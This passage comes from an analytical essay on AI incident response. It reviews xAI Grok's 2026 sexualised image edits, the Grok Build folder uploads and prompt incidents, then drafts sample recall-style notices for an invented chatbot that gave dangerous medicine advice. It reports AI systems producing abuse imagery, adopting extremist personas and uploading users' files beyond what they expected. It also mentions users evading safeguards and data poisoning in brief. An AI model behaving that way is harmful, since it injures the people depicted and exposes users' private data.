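Harrison Dupré (2026) recalls in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* that Musk at first laughed at the edited images and praised the growth in users. On 31 December he shared a picture of himself in a bikini. In a lawsuit reported by Stempel (2026), the city of Baltimore calls this a "public endorsement" of the feature.

X first stopped free users from requesting edits in public replies to Grok. TechSpot found that they could still edit pictures on the desktop site, in Grok's separate app, or by pressing on a picture in the phone app. On 14 January, two days after the British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation, X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing for any user, including paying ones. X also said it would block users from generating such pictures in places where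 they are illegal.

The announcement was easy to misread. It covered "the Grok account" on X, but many people would have taken it to mean all of Grok. The next afternoon, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter pictures through an edit button, and reporters at The Verge managed to undress people in pictures. The law firm Crowell & Moring treated the two measures as one in a summary, telling readers that the editing ban applied only where such pictures were illegal. A list of every route to the editor, with the status of each, would have prevented both problems, and writing it might have shown X which routes it had missed.

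On the same day, Musk wrote that he was aware of "literally zero" naked underage images from Grok. This doesn't directly contradict the campaign group's estimate, because a sexualised image need not show nudity, but he was answering a narrower question than people were asking. He also invited users to try to break the image safeguards and reply with the results. Companies pay testers to do this in private, but doing it in public put the people in the pictures at risk, because the tool's failures are pictures of abuse.

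Ofcom called the new measures "a welcome development" and continued its investigation. The Nightly's *X blocks Grok from editing real people into bikinis after abuse allegations* reported that Malaysia and Indonesia moved to block Grok. According to the D.C. Attorney General's office's notice, *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit Images*, a group of US attorneys general wanted X to go beyond blocking new images and remove existing ones, act against the users responsible, and let people decide whether Grok could edit their posts. These demands concern people who may never have used Grok, and X's announcement gave them no way to get help.

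Problems continued all year. In June, International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that WIRED had found explicit fakes still hosted by Grok, and that xAI then removed those WIRED had identified. In September, Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026) reported that the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had found Grok still generating banned material.

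On 23 November Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX and its subsidiaries, alleging that the companies weakened Grok's safeguards to attract users and then misled the public about them. *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results when they tested Grok shortly before the suit. No court has ruled on the allegations.

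In its defence, the company says it prohibits such images, screens every prompt and picture, and reports offenders to the police. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) quotes its statement that the people responsible were "working aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it "acted promptly" to tighten them. *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that xAI had sued a user for the first time in July, a South Carolina man, over images he had allegedly made.

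Three million images in 11 days is about 190 a minute, and people could ask for them in a few ordinary words. That looks much more like a product doing what most users asked than a campaign to get around its safeguards. Some users surely did work hard to get around them, and they are responsible for what they made. Microsoft had at least accepted some responsibility when it accused Tay's users.

European regulators face a similar test of credibility. The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The week a new EU ban on "nudification" tools took effect, Vergnolle (2026) asked in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce those it has.

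### Grok Build, July 2026

In the most recent episode, users of Grok Build, xAI's programming tool, discovered that running it in a folder could upload the whole folder to xAI's cloud storage. One user reported losing control of passwords, documents and photographs this way. xAI switched off the uploads, Musk promised that all the data would be "completely and utterly deleted", and on 15 July the company published the tool's code.

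Willison read the code and found that the upload function now returned a fixed error message, which is good evidence that xAI had really paused the feature. But xAI published the code without its history, so nobody could see when the uploads had begun. Outsiders also can't confirm whether xAI deleted data from its servers. Willison had seen no official explanation of why the tool uploaded so much.

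### Did the remedies work?

| Episode | Cause given | Who or what xAI blamed | Remedy | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | An instruction nobody had approved | A new employee from OpenAI | Removed the instruction | Another unapproved change in May |
| May 2025 | An "unauthorised modification" | An unnamed person | Published prompts, stricter review, constant monitoring | In July a line xAI blamed was missing from the published prompts |
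| 8 July 2025 | Old instructions brought back by a code change | The code; Musk also blamed users and training data | Removed the code and published a new prompt | Grok 4 picked up "MechaHitler" from the web within days |
| 15 July 2025 | Web searches about Grok and Musk | Grok 4's search behaviour | New instructions, with public wording | xAI soon made one of them stricter |
| January 2026 | Misuse of image editing | Users | Limits on free users, then on edits and by country | Reporters could still edit pictures the next day |
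| July 2026 | None found | Nobody | Uploads off, deletion promised, code published | Outsiders confirmed the first and third only |

Small remedies whose results anyone could inspect held up best, while broad assurances about review, monitoring and safeguards did worse. xAI repeatedly changed a public product without enough testing, but the causes of the six episodes were different enough that no single repair would have prevented them all.

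Readers connected the episodes anyway. In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger thezvi wrote of the July posts that "Three (escalating) times is enemy action". Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* had already discussed the May replies alongside February's instruction and the long-standing suspicion that Musk or his deputies adjusted Grok for political reasons.

### Past crises and new blame

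Crisis researchers would expect repeated interventions to wear out trust. People may put one failure down to bad luck, but several suggest a lasting fault in the company. In *Impact of Past Crises on Current Crisis Communication* (2004), Coombs found that a history of similar crises damaged an organisation's reputation even when the new crisis was an accident. An earlier experiment by Coombs and Sherry Holladay (2001) found that a bad record made people judge an organisation more harshly, but a good record protected it no better than a neutral one.

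If that null result holds for AI, a developer can't count on goodwill from years of reliable service to protect it during a bad week. But the participants were reading about organisations rather than using their products every day.

*Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) separated the effects of repeated failure and dishonesty on trust. Participants played a game for money in which they could pass their stake to a partner, who received three times the amount and could return half or keep everything. Partners who first kept the money won back trust if they then consistently returned half. When the partner had also lied about their intentions, trust never fully recovered, even after a promise, an apology and a run of fair behaviour. A promise to change sped up recovery, but less so if the partner had lied before.

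The experiment suggests that six honest failures may do less lasting damage to trust than two failures and one false statement about them. However, it studied trust in a game partner rather than in a chatbot company, and nobody has shown that xAI lied about its prompts.

### Warnings that prove needless

None of the Grok episodes was a false alarm, because the harm was public each time. After a needless withdrawal, people may ignore the next notice, and by Anthropic's account the Fable 5 order was close to needless. The best evidence on this effect comes from American tornado warnings, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

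| Study | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter (2009), *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* | Compared US tornado casualties from 1986 to 2004 between areas with more and fewer false alarms | A rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate went with 12% to 29% more deaths |
| Trainor and colleagues (2015), *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* | Survey matched with each county's record | People in counties with more false alarms took less protective action, but their own estimate of the rate made no difference |
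| Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), *Cry Wolf Effect?* | Four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern US | A county's real rate did not predict protective action, and people who thought false alarms common were more likely to take shelter |

The first result is alarming because it is based on deaths rather than intentions. But areas with many false alarms may also differ in housing or in how well people can see a storm coming, and a regression can adjust only for measured differences. The surveys have the same problem, and they also rely on what people say they do. It is fair to conclude that needless warnings sometimes reduce compliance, but that the effect isn't large or consistent enough to appear in every study.

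A laboratory study suggests how to reduce the loss of trust from false alarms. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes wrong. Making false alarms slightly rarer did not significantly change how often people followed the advice. Adding the probability of frost did, and it also improved their decisions. A developer could similarly write that it has paused a feature on weak evidence and thinks a serious fault unlikely, so the notice would still be accurate if there turned out to be no fault.

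Staying silent can also reduce trust. Ripberger and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people trusted the US weather service less if they thought it gave false alarms or missed tornadoes. Users who discover that a developer fixed a model without telling them are in much the same position as residents who got no warning of a tornado.

Tornado warnings also require more of people than most rollback notices do. A family has to get to a shelter, while a user whose model has changed may not need to do anything. Compliance with a notice matters when users need to recheck medical answers or stop running a tool, as Grok Build's users had to.

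### Two opposite dangers

Broken promises make later explanations less credible. Suppose a customer is 80% sure that a developer is careful, and thinks a careful developer breaks 20% of its promises and a careless one 70%. After one broken promise the customer should be 53% sure, after two 25%, and after three 9%. Recovery is slower. After two broken promises, the developer would have to keep three in a row before the customer was as confident as at the start. The numbers are invented, and real people may forgive more or less, but the example shows why xAI's modest notice of 15 July was better than another sweeping pledge.

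The other danger is that developers learn not to announce rollbacks. Suppose announcing a rollback does a developer 10 units of harm through bad press, and being caught in a silent fix does 40. Silence then does less harm to the developer on average whenever the chance of being caught is below 25%. If critics become twice as harsh about announced rollbacks, the threshold rises to 50%, and more faults go unannounced. Cheap outside monitoring, like the hourly checks by Chauvin and colleagues, discourages silence by making discovery more likely.

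xAI's published prompts show how this can go wrong. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared developers and found that xAI had published Grok's prompts and promised regular updates, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed none for their most capable systems. Critics could catch the missing line only because xAI had published the others. They were right to complain, but a rival watching the coverage might have concluded that publishing nothing was safer.

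The state lawsuits could have a similar effect, because a cautious lawyer might advise the next company not to announce a fix at all. Oregon cites X's announcement of 14 January and alleges that the measures did not fully solve the problem. It asks the court to count each misleading statement as a separate violation, and state law allows up to $25,000 for each wilful violation. But Oregon also alleges that the companies failed to disclose known defects, so it would be better for companies to describe a fix no more broadly than tests support.

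Both dangers shrink if people blame developers more for false statements, broken promises and hidden fixes than for rollbacks that are announced promptly and described accurately. Such a rollback should bring a developer little blame beyond that for the original fault.

### What data would separate these effects

We can't tell from Grok's history which of these effects is at work, because the episodes differed in severity, subject and explanation, and many people's views of xAI depend on their views of Musk. Usage figures don't help much either. SpaceX reported about 117 million monthly users of Grok's AI features in March 2026, after five of the six episodes, but the image editor itself had attracted many of them.

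A fairly cheap experiment could separate the causes. Every participant would read about the same new fault and the same notice, but the developer's record would vary from one participant to another.

| Record shown to participants | Trust should fall, compared with no record, if |
|---|---|
| Two announced rollbacks, promises kept | Repetition alone wears out trust |
| Two announced rollbacks, promises broken | Repetition or broken promises do the damage |
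| Two silent fixes that outsiders discovered | Repetition or concealment does the damage |

A fourth group would see no record. The study would need about 250 people per group, or roughly 1,000 across the four, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation between two groups. A fifth group could read about a rollback that proved unnecessary, to test the effect of false alarms.

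Evidence from real behaviour would be more convincing. A developer could survey the same users before and after each intervention, compare them with users of a rival chatbot, and record how many followed the advice in each notice. Researchers would also need a list of interventions that includes unannounced ones, and compiling it would probably require outside monitoring or a legal duty to keep records. They could then check whether unannounced fixes become more common after the press or a court punishes a company that announced a fix.

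## What should each notice contain?

A developer that has just pulled a faulty model has little time to write a careful statement, so it should decide most of the content beforehand. Existing guidance covers parts of this task, though nobody wrote it for ordinary chatbot faults.

### Existing guidance

The 2023 framework by O'Brien and colleagues, *Deployment Corrections*, divides the response to an incident into four stages.

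1. **Preparation.** The developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for acting, decides who may act and agrees fallbacks with customers.
2. **Monitoring and analysis.** It watches the model in use and separates real alarms from false ones.
3. **Execution.** It restricts or removes the model, alerts officials and moves critical customers to their fallbacks.
4. **Recovery and follow-up.** It repairs and tests the model, decides whether to restore it, notifies customers, considers refunds and reviews what it missed.

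The researchers would contact safety-critical customers first, such as companies that run mental health apps, and explain the problem and the possible replacements. For individual subscribers, they think a public announcement, an email and another update when the model returns may be enough. They don't draft any of these messages. They are also mainly concerned with catastrophes that could kill millions of people, which are far more severe than a fault that puts a few people in hospital.

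US rules on product recalls can guide the wording. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), companies should use simple language, clearly state the potential for injury or death, and write to people directly where possible, since direct notice works best. Notices ordered by the CPSC, the US consumer product regulator, must also describe known incidents and injuries. eCFR's *Recall communications*, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule, adds that companies should be brief, give people an easy way to reply, and follow up with those who don't. They should also leave out promotional material and irrelevant qualifications, which would have required Microsoft to cut the 71% thumbs-up figure from its first post about Bing's long chats.

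Developers have promised much less. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI commits to investigating the cause, scope and impact of safety incidents and to reporting them where the law requires. It will also consider whether other "external outreach is advisable", but it does not promise to tell users. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic commits to telling its board promptly about a confirmed breach of the policy that involves a material safety risk, and says that it "may provide public notice". That policy concerns catastrophic risks, so bad medical advice would probably fall outside it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no information on a Google DeepMind framework for reporting serious incidents.

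OpenAI went further with *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, the voluntary scheme under which it disclosed six incidents in September 2026. Such reports help researchers and officials, but someone who has just followed a model's dangerous advice needs a warning within hours.

Software engineers have the most developed practice for writing the later account. Google's *Postmortem Culture* lists events that commonly require a postmortem, including a release rollback and a fault that monitoring missed, and advises teams to agree on the list before anything goes wrong. OpenAI promises a retrospective only "if needed". Google's postmortems are also blameless, which means they describe what contributed to a failure without accusing any person or team, because an engineer who expects punishment has a reason to leave things out. In a public postmortem, the company itself should still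 accept blame. xAI did roughly the opposite in February 2025, when a co-founder drew attention to a new employee's previous job at OpenAI.

### What to include

| Include in every notice | Basis |
|---|---|
| The product, version and dates affected | Recall rules |
| What went wrong and how it could hurt someone | Recall rules |
| What the reader should do now | Recall rules and crisis communication theory |
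| A way to reply or get help | Recall rules |
| What the developer doesn't know | Public health guidance |
| Who made the decision | Judgement |
| What the developer is withholding | Judgement |
| When the next update will come | Judgement, though good outage notices often do this |

Recommendations marked "judgement" rest on argument, not on a rule or a study. The wording of the samples below is all judgement, and nobody has tested it on users.

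### An invented incident

Suppose a company called Larkfield runs a chatbot, Wren, with 20 million users. On Monday 1 March it releases Wren 4.2, which it has trained to give shorter answers. People who miss a dose of many medicines should take it when they remember, but skip it if the next dose is nearly due. Wren 4.2 sometimes leaves out the advice about skipping, so some users take two doses close together, which can be dangerous with a blood thinner or a heart medicine.

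On Wednesday at 13:10 UTC, a pharmacist phones Larkfield about a customer who did this. Staff reproduce the fault by 13:40. At 13:50 the incident lead on duty orders a patch that makes Wren refuse questions about doses, and a rollback to Wren 4.1. Larkfield publishes its first notice at 14:10, on its website and above the text box in the app.

> **Wren has given some people dangerous advice about missed medicine.** Since Monday 1 March at 09:00 UTC, Wren 4.2 has told some people who missed a dose to take it even when the next one was due. Taking two doses close together can cause serious harm. If you did this, call a pharmacist, doctor or poison centre now, even if you feel well. Do not stop taking your medicine because of this notice. Our incident lead decided to restore the previous version, Wren 4.1, and we have begun doing so. Until we finish, Wren should refuse questions about doses,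 but please do not rely on it for any medical question. We do not yet know the cause, how many people received this advice, or whether other medical answers are wrong. We are withholding only users' conversations, to protect their privacy. We will post again by 18:00 UTC, even if we have learned nothing new. To report an answer or get help, use the button below or phone us.

Larkfield tells people to keep taking their medicine, because a frightening notice could itself lead them to stop. It says only that Wren "should" refuse, because staff have barely tested the patch. It promises a time for the next update, which it can control, but not for the repair. It gives the decision-maker's role but not their name, because naming them might lead to harassment.

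Business customers get an email at the same moment, and staff start phoning those with health products.

> **Urgent: stop using wren-4.2 for health questions**
>
> Requests to "wren-4.2" and "wren-latest" can return dangerous advice about missed doses of medicine. The fault began on Monday 1 March at 09:00 UTC. We have not found it in "wren-4.1".
>
> 1. Switch to "wren-4.1", or to your own staff if your product gives health advice. At 15:00 UTC we will switch off "wren-4.2", and requests to it will fail. We will point "wren-latest" to "wren-4.1".
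> 2. Search your records for questions about missed doses. We do not store your users' conversations, so we cannot do this for you.
> 3. Warn anyone who may have received the advice. You can copy the attached message.
>
> We do not know the cause, or whether your own instructions to the model affect how often the fault appears. Our incident lead decided to withdraw "wren-4.2". We are not naming other affected customers. Please reply to confirm you have read this. We will update you by 18:00 UTC and will credit your use of "wren-4.2".

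Under the FDA rule, companies similarly ask their direct customers to pass a warning on where appropriate. Larkfield needs its customers to do this because it can't reach people who use Wren through a pharmacy's app. Switching off "wren-4.2" after 50 minutes will break some customers' software, but Larkfield judges that less harmful than letting an app that nobody is watching go on giving the advice.

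By 18:00 the company knows more, and has found a mistake in its first notice.

> **Update: we have restored Wren 4.1 for everyone.** We finished at 16:50 UTC. **Correction:** we told you the fault began on Monday, but about 1% of users had Wren 4.2 in a trial from Sunday 28 February at 20:00 UTC. If you asked about medicine on Sunday night, our warning applies to you too. In 2,000 test questions about missed doses, Wren 4.2 gave the dangerous advice 120 times and Wren 4.1 never did. We are using an automated search to find people who asked about missed doses, and will message them tonight. We are keeping users' conversations private. We still do not know the cause or whether anyone has come to serious harm. Our head of safety decided to keep Wren 4.2 offline. We will post again on Thursday by 12:00 UTC.

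Larkfield reports the test result without calling the old version safe. When a fault doesn't appear in n independent tests, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 2,000 tests, that is 0.15%, or about one answer in 670. The company should also send the correction to business customers, who might otherwise search only their records from Monday onward.

### Writing to people who may have been harmed

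Larkfield's search turns up about 30,000 people who asked Wren 4.2 about a missed dose. At the 6% rate in the tests, roughly 1,800 of them got the dangerous advice. Larkfield writes to all 30,000, since an unnecessary message takes only a minute to read. If it wrote only to people whose answers its software flagged, and the software missed 5% of the bad answers, about 90 people who got the dangerous advice would not be warned. The subject line is "Safety message about a recent Wren answer", which leaves out the medical topic because someone else may see it on a locked phone.

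> You recently asked Wren about a missed dose of medicine. Wren gave some people dangerous advice, and your answer may have included it. **If you took two doses close together,** call a pharmacist, doctor or poison centre now, even if you feel well, and tell them what you took and when. If you have collapsed, had a seizure or are struggling to breathe, call an ambulance. **If you did not take two doses close together,** keep taking your medicine as prescribed. If you asked for someone else, please contact them now. We are sorry. You did nothing wrong by asking. You can open and save the conversation here, and speak to a nurse for free on this number. Using the helpline does not affect your right to make a claim. We found your conversation with an automated search, and no staff have read it. We do not know whether you followed the advice. We are not telling anyone else that you received this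 message. Our head of safety decided to send it. We will write again by 12 March to explain the cause.

Some people will dislike learning that Larkfield searched their conversations, but not searching would leave them at risk. The company should therefore search as narrowly as it can and tell them about the search. Larkfield can reach people who used Wren without an account, or who deleted the conversation, only through the public notice.

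### The postmortem and the return

Larkfield publishes its postmortem on Friday 12 March. A real one would be several times as long, with a full timeline.

> From 28 February to 3 March, Wren 4.2 gave about 1,800 people dangerous advice about missed doses. So far 23 have told us they followed it, two of whom went to hospital and are now home. Others may have followed it without telling us. We trained this version to write shorter answers, and it learned to leave out the advice to skip a missed dose when the next one is close. When we retrained it without that change, the fault disappeared from our tests. We missed the fault before launch because our medical tests were multiple choice and could not detect omissions in written answers. A pharmacist who tried Wren 4.2 before launch reported two dangerous answers, but our release committee thought such answers were rare and went ahead. That was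 the wrong decision, and the company is responsible for it. After launch, we left a user's complaint in our general support queue for almost two days. Complaints about medicine now go straight to the incident lead, and pharmacists will test written answers before every launch, with the power to block it. We will report on these changes by 9 April. We do not know why the fault was more common in long conversations. We are withholding users' conversations and anything that could identify the people who went to hospital. Our head of safety approved this account.

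The notice should keep the pharmacist's warning, the sentence managers would most want to cut, because it shows that better tests alone would not have prevented the launch. OpenAI made a similar admission about its expert testers in its postmortem on GPT-4o.

A corrected version is ready on Tuesday 6 April.

> Wren 4.3 replaces the version we withdrew in March. It reaches 5% of users today, and we will extend it only if we find no serious fault. In 20,000 test questions about missed doses, Wren 4.2 gave dangerous advice 1,190 times and Wren 4.3 gave it once. Pharmacists at a university repeated the comparison with their own questions, and you can read their report here. Wren can still be wrong, so we recommend checking any dose with a pharmacist. "wren-latest" will stay on Wren 4.1 until 4 May so that business customers can test the new version first. We do not know how Wren 4.3 performs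 in the 12 languages we have not tested. We are keeping our test questions private so that future models cannot learn the answers. The release committee and our medical safety lead approved this release, and either could have refused. We will report again on 20 April, or sooner if we stop the release.

### What to prepare beforehand

Larkfield could act 40 minutes after the pharmacist's call only because it had settled several things in advance. O'Brien and colleagues cite Microsoft's Kevin Scott, who similarly said preparation had reduced red tape when the company had to repair Bing's chatbot.

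Someone with the authority to order a rollback should be on duty at all times. In one of the framework's scenarios, a model begins hijacking other users' requests at night while the chief executive is asleep. The head of the security team consults an agreed playbook and shuts the model down without waiting for permission. Toyota's factories similarly let any worker on the line pull a cord to stop it. O'Brien and colleagues don't recommend how to divide this authority at an AI company. As a matter of judgement, a sensible rule is to let one person on duty order any action the company can reverse within a day, and to leave permanent withdrawals to senior managers.

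The company needs separate contact lists for health and other critical services, ordinary businesses, individual users and regulators, with phone numbers for the first group. It should also list the legal reporting deadlines that apply to it.

Developers should practise rollbacks in drills to learn how long they take. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o. The drill should include saving the faulty version and its records before replacing them, so that investigators can examine them later.

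Lawyers and medical advisers can approve the fixed parts of each message months ahead, so that only the facts of the incident need checking on the day. FDA's *Initiation of Voluntary Recalls Under 21 CFR Part 7, Subpart C* advises companies to prepare for prompt recall messages and public notices. O'Brien and colleagues add that contracts should exempt emergencies from guarantees of uninterrupted service, because otherwise a developer may feel pressure to restore a dangerous model.

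### If the cause is an attack, a security flaw or an order

| Cause | What changes | Sample sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | Larkfield accuses nobody without evidence, and withholds the method until a fix is in place | "Someone planted false dosage advice on websites that Wren reads. We should have checked those sources." |
| Security flaw | It warns other companies with the same flaw privately, and gives a date for publishing the details | "We are fixing a security flaw that may affect other services. We will publish the details on 19 April." |
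| Government order | It names the authority and the law, and separates the official reason from its own view | "The medicines regulator ordered this withdrawal. It gave the reason below. We have asked to see its evidence." |

O'Brien and colleagues suggest warning other developers about attackers through industry groups that share intelligence, and about weaknesses in the system itself through coordinated disclosure. The instructions to someone who has taken two doses stay the same in all three cases, and neither an embargo nor a dispute with a regulator justifies delaying them.

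### Objections

People stop reading notices if they get too many. Larkfield shows all its users one warning, sends personal messages to 30,000 of them (0.15%), and posts later updates only on a web page. O'Brien and colleagues worry that developers' own security staff may similarly learn to ignore alarms that are usually false, and recommend grading alarms by severity. Grading notices to users the same way seems reasonable, though it leaves the developer to decide what counts as severe.

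A company with four employees can't keep someone on duty every night. It could use an automatic limit, like one in the framework's scenarios that cuts off most users when more than 3% of answers get a poor rating. But that limit would not have caught Wren's fault, because few users knew the advice was bad. A company that can't respond at night should probably not let its chatbot advise on doses. Even a small company can prepare a page of agreed wording and a list of phone numbers in an afternoon. A later version of Google's *Postmortem Culture* advises teams to start with a very basic procedure and improve it.

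Templates can sound insincere, particularly when they include an apology. Larkfield's template should therefore fix the order of the facts and leave the apology blank, for a person to write once the company knows what it is apologising for. For this reason, the first notice doesn't contain an apology. Readers who need to know whether to call a poison centre are unlikely to mind plain sentences.

Lawyers will object most to the postmortem, because a plaintiff would certainly quote the passage about the pharmacist's warning. But plaintiffs can usually demand the company's internal records, so omitting the warning may only delay its discovery and make the company look dishonest. Lawyers should check that each statement is accurate, and may reasonably hold back a disputed claim about the cause of a particular injury. They should not delay the message to the 30,000, because stopping people from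 taking a second dose prevents injuries they could sue over.
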